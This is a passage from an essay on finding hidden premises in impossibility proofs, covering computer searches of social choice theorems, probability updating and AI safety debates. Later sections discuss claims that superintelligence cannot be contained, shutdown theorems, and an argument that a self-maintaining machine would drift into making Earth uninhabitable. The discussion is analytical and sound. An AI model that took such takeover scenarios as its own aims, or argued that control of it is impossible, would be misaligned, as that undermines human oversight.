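If p is the target possibility, the table also contains two countermodels. In one, the ferry sailed without the post, and in the other, it brought the post and somebody missed it. Only evidence can show which of these happened, if either did, so the next step is to ask the harbour master.

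The consistency check can fail even when the premises contain a good argument against P. If we replace r with "the post plane landed" and add "if the plane landed, the post arrived", the auxiliary premises contradict one another without p, because they imply both that the post arrived and that it did not. But if we delete the premise that the plane landed, we still have p, p → q and not-q, which make a good argument about the ferry. So a failed check doesn't clear P, but the prover then has to say which premises the argument relies on and drop the others.

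Few real premises are this simple, and for a proof about machines or voters, somebody usually has to imagine the countermodels. Trying the smallest cases and the infinite ones helps, because authors often have neither in mind. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about finite sets of policies fails when there are just two policies, and Arrow's theorem fails when there are infinitely many voters. Another useful method is to suppose that somebody has achieved P and ask how they did it. People who had contained a superintelligent program would probably have limited what it could do, without predicting everything it would try. That answer reveals the premise that containment requires a perfect checker.

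### Searching by computer

For some proofs, a computer can do the whole search. The computer scientists Tang and Lin showed how in 2009, using Arrow's theorem, and Chatterjee and Sen (2014) explain the method in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*. Tang and Lin first proved by hand that if some rule met Arrow's conditions in a larger case, some rule would also meet them with two voters and three options, so they only had to settle that small case.

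Without ties, each voter has 6 possible rankings, so two voters can combine them in 36 ways, and a rule assigns one of 6 group rankings to each combination. That makes 6³⁶ rules, or about 10²⁸, too many to list. Tang and Lin expressed the conditions as one long formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), the solver took less than a second on a desktop computer to show that the formula cannot be true. Tang and Lin also had a computer build rules piece by piece and abandon each one as soon as it broke a condition. This gave them new proofs of three known theorems, including Arrow's and Sen's, and one theorem that nobody had suspected.

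The new theorem concerns Arrow's independence condition. Of the 6³⁶ rules, only 94 satisfy it. A reader can check this number by hand:

- Six rules ignore the voters and always give the same ranking.
- Two make one of the voters a dictator, and two more always reverse one voter's ranking.
- The rest hold everything fixed except the order of two neighbouring options. There are 6 ways to choose what stays fixed and 14 ways to let the voters decide the rest, which makes 84 rules.

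Independence alone excludes nearly everything. Chatterjee and Sen believe that nobody could have guessed this result without a computer. It helps identify the responsible premise in Arrow's theorem, because the standard proofs rely heavily on weak Pareto and make that condition look more important than it is. But the count measures only how much independence excludes, not whether a good voting rule should satisfy it.

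In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2014, first published in 2011) extended the method from checking known theorems to finding new ones. They studied how a person who can rank individual items should rank sets of them, when she will receive one item from the set but cannot choose which. They tested every combination of 20 conditions from the literature, about a million in all, with up to eight items. They also proved that if conditions of a certain logical form conflict for a small number of items, they conflict for any larger number.

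Testing all of the roughly 8.4 million cases at one second each would have taken about 100 days. The computer finished in about one day because most cases did not need testing, since adding premises to an inconsistent set never makes it consistent and removing premises from a consistent set never makes it inconsistent. The search found 312,432 inconsistent combinations, all of which come from 84 minimal theorems, so nearly every inconsistent combination contains at least one premise that the contradiction doesn't need.

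One of the 84 theorems states, trivially, that nobody can both like and dislike uncertainty in the same choices. A longer proof with both conditions among its auxiliary premises would fail the consistency check, whatever its target.

A more interesting theorem has four conditions. Suppose a diner prefers curry to pasta, pasta to soup and soup to toast, and the kitchen will serve her one dish from a list.

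- **Simple dominance.** A list of two dishes is worse than the better dish alone and better than the worse dish alone.
- **Independence.** If one list is better than another, adding the same new dish to both does not reverse their order.
- **Simple uncertainty aversion.** A middling dish for certain is better than a list of one better dish and one worse dish.
- **Simple top monotonicity.** If two lists of two dishes have the same worse dish, the list with the better alternative is better.

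The contradiction takes four steps:

1. By uncertainty aversion, pasta is better than "curry or soup". Add toast to both. By independence, "pasta or toast" is at least as good as "curry, soup or toast".
2. By dominance, "soup or toast" is better than toast. Add curry to both. By independence, "curry, soup or toast" is at least as good as "curry or toast".
3. So, by transitivity, "pasta or toast" is at least as good as "curry or toast".
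4. But by top monotonicity, "curry or toast" is better than "pasta or toast".

The computer also produced four rankings, each of which meets three of the conditions and breaks the other, so the proof needs all four. A simple ranking that breaks only independence orders lists by their worst dish and breaks ties by their best. By this rule, pasta beats "curry or soup", because soup is worse than pasta. If the kitchen adds toast to both lists, toast becomes the worst dish on each, so the rule compares their best dishes and the list with curry now wins.

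In 2000 Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu published a theorem stating that only this rule meets all four conditions. Ritxar Arlegi pointed out in 2003 that the rule breaks independence. He did not show that no rule meets all four, which Geist and Endriss discovered only by running their search.

### What a computer cannot check

A proof-checking program accepts a step only if it follows from what the user has entered, so it exposes any unstated premise in a proof. Freek Wiedijk and Tobias Nipkow have used such programs to check known proofs of Arrow's theorem. Such a program would have rejected Arrow's original argument at the gap that Blau found.

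Formal work also reveals the premise that the electorate is finite. Geist and Endriss report that Endriss and Umberto Grandi showed in 2009 that Arrow's theorem is equivalent to the claim that no finite case makes all the sentences on a certain list true. The sentences are written in first-order logic, a standard formal language. Fishburn's rule for infinitely many voters satisfies Arrow's conditions, so no program can derive a contradiction from those sentences alone. The proof also needs the premise that the number of voters is finite, which first-order logic has no general way to express. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* reports that Grandi and Endriss's attempts to generate proofs automatically failed beyond the smallest cases.

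*A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) points out that machine-checked proofs are hard for outsiders to follow because they are source code written for one particular program. Most readers therefore have to trust that the code states the theorem they care about.

The program can't judge whether a premise is reasonable, because it attaches no meaning to the words. In the theorem about the diner, a list meant dishes from which the kitchen picks one. Geist and Endriss mention two other readings, in which the diner chooses from the list herself or receives everything on it. If she likes curry more than pasta, she should prefer curry alone to "curry or pasta" when the kitchen picks. When she picks, she may not care, since she can have curry either way. When she gets everything, she may prefer both. The computer's proof is valid on all three readings, but its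 premise of simple dominance is reasonable only when the kitchen picks.

Definitions in proofs about AI raise the same problem. Panigrahy and Sharan called the first condition of their theorem "safety" and then renamed it "accuracy", and a proof checker would have accepted the theorem under either name.

The search works only for problems that somebody can reduce to a small finite case. Chatterjee and Sen think it unlikely to help with voting rules that use chance, or with goods that people can divide into any amounts. Most of the AI proofs in earlier sections cover all programs, all policies or all possible questions, so people still have to look for their hidden premises by hand.

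### How far a conflict should lower belief

Suppose a proof is valid and its premises, including P, form a minimal inconsistent set. Let p be the probability someone assigned to P before seeing the proof, and let h be the probability that H is true if P is.

With p = 0.5 and h = 0.95, P is true in 500 of 1,000 equally likely possible cases, and H is also true in 475 of those 500. The proof rules out these 475 cases, leaving 525. P is true in 25 of the remaining cases, so its probability is now 25/525, or about 0.05.

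In general, the proof rules out a share ph of the cases and leaves 1 − ph. P is true in a share p(1 − h) of the original cases, all of which remain. So

new probability of P = p(1 − h) / (1 − ph).

If h is 0.6 instead of 0.95, the new probability is about 0.29. An easier way to remember the formula is that learning that P and H conflict multiplies the odds on P by 1 − h. The table gives the new probability for several starting points.

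| Probability of P before the proof | h = 0.6 | h = 0.95 | h = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

For angle trisection, h is 1, so the probability of P falls to zero whatever it was before. But someone with strong independent evidence for P can accept a proof with fairly good premises and still think P is likely.

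The number h is the probability of H given that P is true. This may be much lower than the probability of H in general, so it is easy to use the wrong number. People like the witnesses who say the butler was in Leeds may tell the truth 95% of the time, but if the butler is guilty, he had a reason to bribe them. Setting h to 0.95 would lower the probability of his guilt from 0.5 to 0.05. If the motive for bribery reduces h to 0.6, the probability falls only to 0.29.

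The proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence is a more extreme case, because anyone who did contain one would very probably have done so without a perfect checker. If h is 0.1, the proof lowers a 0.5 probability of containment only to 0.47.

The discovery also lowers the probability of H. If P and H were independent beforehand, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95, the probability of H falls to about 0.90. The less certain of the two loses more probability. This partly answers an old worry in the philosophy of science, which the psychologist Gershman (2019) discusses as the Duhem–Quine thesis. Scientists always test a theory together with auxiliary hypotheses, so the theory's supporters can keep blaming the auxiliaries whenever a prediction fails.

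Supporters of P are sometimes right to blame H. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and doubted that they knew of all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some blamed another unseen planet, but this time Newton's law needed correcting. Under the formula, supporters of P may blame H as long as they have good evidence for P, but each new proof with a different and plausible H lowers the odds of P again.

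### Long lists and missing premises

Most proofs have several auxiliary premises, and h is then the probability that all of them are true if P is. If a proof relies on ten independent premises, each with a probability of 0.95, h is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the proof lowers the probability of P from 0.5 to only about 0.29.

The ten premises may not be independent. If they always hold or fail together, h is 0.95 and P falls to 0.05. If no two of them ever fail together, h is only 0.5 and P falls only to 0.33. Premises that describe the same idealised agent will often fail together, since whatever makes a real agent violate one tends to make it violate others. In that case the list weakens the proof less than its length suggests.

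A premise that nobody has thought of can't be listed, but one can still allow for it. Suppose the listed premises have a joint probability of 0.99 if P is true, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the proof also relies on an unnoticed false premise. Then h is about 0.89, and the probability of P falls from 0.5 to about 0.10. Without the allowance, it would have fallen to 0.01.

One in ten is a guess, and there is little to base a better figure on, because lists of no-go theorems that physicists got around leave out the ones that held. The allowance should at least depend on how closely the theorem has been examined. It should be smaller for a theorem that a computer has checked, or that hostile experts have studied for decades, than for one in a preprint from last month.

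Using probabilities here at all is also a problem, because standard probability theory gives a contradiction probability zero from the start. If P and H conflict, anyone who gave P a probability of 0.5 and thought H was probably true as well was already breaking the theory's rules, and the theory leaves nothing for them to learn from the proof. The formula gets around this by treating the proof like testimony, as though a reliable friend had reported that P and H are not both true without explaining why.

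That is a sensible approximation for people, who never see everything that follows from their beliefs. But it leaves out whatever else they learn from the proof. Working through it, they may find that H is much stronger than it looked. Readers of Scriven who notice that "both can do enough" has two meanings should lower h before they apply the formula. They may also learn that P would conflict with many weaker versions of H. Then showing that H is false does little to defend P, and the formula leaves the probability of P too high.

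### Premises that only keep the mathematics simple

In *Don’t Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a proof's central idea may apply in many settings, but a mathematician has to pick one to write it down, and usually picks the one that keeps the theorem short. Some of the assumptions are therefore stronger than the idea requires, and relaxing them makes the theorem slightly weaker but keeps its main point. For this reason, Wentworth objects when critics pick out an unrealistic assumption and stop there, as they often do.

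In his opening example, Wentworth says that any continuous, monotonic function that doesn't depend on the order of its inputs is addition in disguise, in the way that logarithms turn multiplication into addition. As stated, this is false. For positive numbers, the function f(x, y, z) = xy + yz + zx is continuous, increases with each input, and gives the same result in any order. Both f(1, 5, 1) and f(2, 3, 1) equal 11. If f were addition in disguise, 1 and 5 would contribute as much as 2 and 3 whatever the third number was. But f(1, 5, 2) is 17 and f(2, 3, 2) is 16. The theorem also requires that grouping make no difference, as when (2 × 3) × 4 equals 2 × (3 × 4), and it depends mostly on this premise, which Wentworth left out. His main claim survives this, and continuity and monotonicity may well be dispensable.

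Wentworth's other examples are about rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain axioms, it acts as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. Critics object to one of the axioms, completeness, because nobody has preferences over every possible state of the universe. Wentworth replies that completeness is "really just there to keep the math clean". He says that if an agent has no utility function over some small range of outcomes, others can exploit it using only those outcomes.

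One reader answered that the critics dispute precisely whether the weaker theorem keeps the main point, and complained that the weak version, unlike the strong one, usually rests on loose argument instead of a proof. The reader gave the example of an agent that has no preference between A and B until it has to choose, and then tosses a coin. Nobody can plan a series of trades to exploit preferences that don't exist yet. Another reader first defended completeness, then conceded that the usual argument supports only a ban on circular preferences. But this second reader accepted a 1962 theorem of Robert Aumann's that does without completeness, and counted it in Wentworth's favour, although the utility function it gives is no longer unique.

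Thornley's second shutdown theorem fails without completeness, which is a reason to side with the critics at least some of the time. So the same axiom can be essential to one theorem and only a convenience in another. We can find out which it is by weakening the axiom and checking how much of the conclusion still follows.

| Theorem | Change to the premises | What is left of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
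| Arrow's | replace weak Pareto with a much weaker condition | nearly everything: only a constant rule and dictatorship in reverse become possible |
| Arrow's | drop independence | little: the Borda count becomes possible |
| Kannai and Peleg's | weaken independence | everything, but only for eight or more things |
| Thornley's second | drop completeness | nothing: the agent need not prefer either run in any of the 36 pairs |

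Robert Wilson proved the result in the table's first row, which Chatterjee and Sen call a surprise. Kannai and Peleg's theorem of 1984 is the oldest in the field that Geist and Endriss searched. It shows that independence and a stronger form of dominance contradict each other when there are at least six things to rank. The computer search showed that certain weaker forms of independence still lead to a contradiction, but only with eight or more things. In a related theorem, dropping completeness raised the minimum number of things from five to six.

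Proofs like these strengthen an impossibility claim because a weaker premise is at least as probable as the one it replaces. If a critic gives H a probability of 0.6 given P, she should lower her probability for P from 0.5 to 0.29. If a later proof reaches the same conclusion from a weaker premise, to which she gives 0.95 given P, she should lower it to 0.05 instead. She should also check that the conclusion is the same. Thomas, for example, had to accept a slightly weaker conclusion when he repaired Arrhenius's sixth theorem.

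A theorem can still hold when its assumptions change slightly, yet tell us little about the cases that matter. One of Wentworth's readers gave the example of Aumann's agreement theorem, which says, roughly, that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. A second reader objected that people reach agreement this way all the time, as when a student tells her boyfriend about an event at her university and he believes her. A third replied that this works because he trusts her, and that people with opposed ideologies don't trust each other. The assumption of trust can look like a technicality, but it matters when someone applies the theorem to politics.

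### Who has to prove what

People who try to make advanced AI safe usually assume the problem has a solution. Some critics think this assumption needs an argument. They point out that people spent centuries trying to trisect angles and build perpetual motion machines, and no amount of determination would have helped. They add that engineers may be too optimistic because they mostly hear about solved problems, and that nobody has proved that a machine able to maintain and improve itself could stay safe for as long as it exists. These critics want some safety research funding to go toward attempts at an impossibility proof.

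They also have a positive argument that a machine that maintains itself will eventually kill everyone, even if its designers gave it good aims. Such a machine has to keep detecting and correcting its own errors, but it can monitor only a tiny part of what its components do to their surroundings. Of the effects it misses, those that help the components last and multiply will tend to persist. Hardware can work at temperatures and pressures that would kill people, so over decades or centuries, the argument goes, the machinery will change the planet to suit itself until people can't survive there.

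The usual reply is that a capable machine with good aims would foresee this drift and prevent it. The critics answer that this assumes the kind of control whose possibility is in dispute. They have a point, but their own argument also has a gap, because it needs the premise that some of the unmonitored effects are deadly and that no cruder form of correction would catch them in time. A gardener can keep a path clear without tracking every seed, because she can pull up the weeds when they appear. Nobody has yet derived a contradiction from safe AI and an explicit list of premises about monitoring, so the formula for updating on a conflict doesn't apply. For now, the argument is one consideration in choosing p. The historical examples also bear on that choice, but only weakly. Flying and travelling to the Moon once seemed impossible too, and neither list of examples is a fair sample of hard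 problems.

The essay *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. The title refers to a calculation that Manhattan Project scientists made to be sure the first atomic explosion would not set fire to the air. In the discussion below the essay, its author explains that the proof should show that nobody can guarantee alignment at every level of intelligence. The author hopes such a proof would give governments a much stronger reason to act.

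Several readers doubted that a proof could do this. One pointed out that a result like Turing's would be too weak, because people need only one aligned AI, not a method for testing all of them. The proof would have to show that nobody can verify even one system, and this reader knew of no such theorem. Another suggested that there may already be a countermodel, since one could in principle simulate wise and moral people at 10,000 times normal speed. The author replied that such people might fail at 20,000 or 30,000 times, when greater power brought new temptations. A third reader imagined the head of an AI company telling a senator that one assumption of the proof did not apply to the company's systems and that another was science fiction.

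The table of probabilities supports the sceptics. Someone who regards decent human beings as strong evidence that alignment is possible might start with a probability of 0.99 that it is. A proof whose premises have a probability of 0.95 would lower that to 0.83. One reader also noted that mathematical prizes normally reward a proof of either answer, and the author agreed that this prize should too.

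Much of the dispute over who has the burden of proof comes from treating belief and action alike. Anyone who claims that safe AI is possible needs an argument, and so does anyone who claims that it is impossible, because the lack of a proof on one side doesn't prove the other. But anyone who wants to build something dangerous has to show that it is safe. An engineer who wants to open a bridge has to show that it will stand, even if the neighbours can't prove that all bridges fall. A reader of the essay similarly argued that as long as nobody knows how to control a dangerous AI system, it hardly matters whether control is impossible or just unsolved.

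### Impossibility results as design rules

If P conflicts with H, a designer who wants P can try to make H false. Dardashti gives physicists similar advice when he calls no-go theorems "go theorems". *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, applies the idea to AI by turning sixteen limits into "specifications". Each consists of a boundary that developers can calculate, a figure for the penalty of crossing it, and a rule for designing around it.

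One of the limits applies to systems that look up information in several stages before answering. Guo proves that diagnosing what has gone wrong in such a system requires at least as many independent measures as there are stages, so the false premise is that a single score is enough.

The thesis takes its title from a limit on long chains of reasoning. Guo argues that accuracy collapses past a certain number of steps, which depends on the number and width of a network's layers, and that no amount of training changes this limit. The estimates for twelve transformer architectures range from 19 to 31 steps, and training on the shortest correct solutions recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. The lesson for designers is to hand longer calculations to other software. Guo cites coding tests in which systems with tools did better than the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, though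 both models date from early 2025.

Guo's claim that no training can help deserves the same scrutiny as any other impossibility claim. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed size can carry out very long calculations if it writes down enough intermediate steps. If both results are correct, Guo's must either rely on a premise that theirs doesn't, perhaps about how reliably a network carries out each step, or concern a narrower kind of reasoning. The design rule may still be good advice, since ordinary software is cheaper and more accurate at long calculations.

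Guo's closing claim, "Every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule", is too strong. The method works when designers can change H, for example by adding a tool, collecting more measures or letting a checker refuse. When H is a theorem of arithmetic, they can only settle for a different P, as a geometer does by putting two marks on the ruler.

Design rules can also conflict with one another. Guo groups sixteen rules into four areas, which make six pairs. The thesis proves that rules from one pair of areas can be combined and reports an obstruction for another pair. The other four pairs are open problems, so nobody yet knows whether a single system could follow all sixteen rules.
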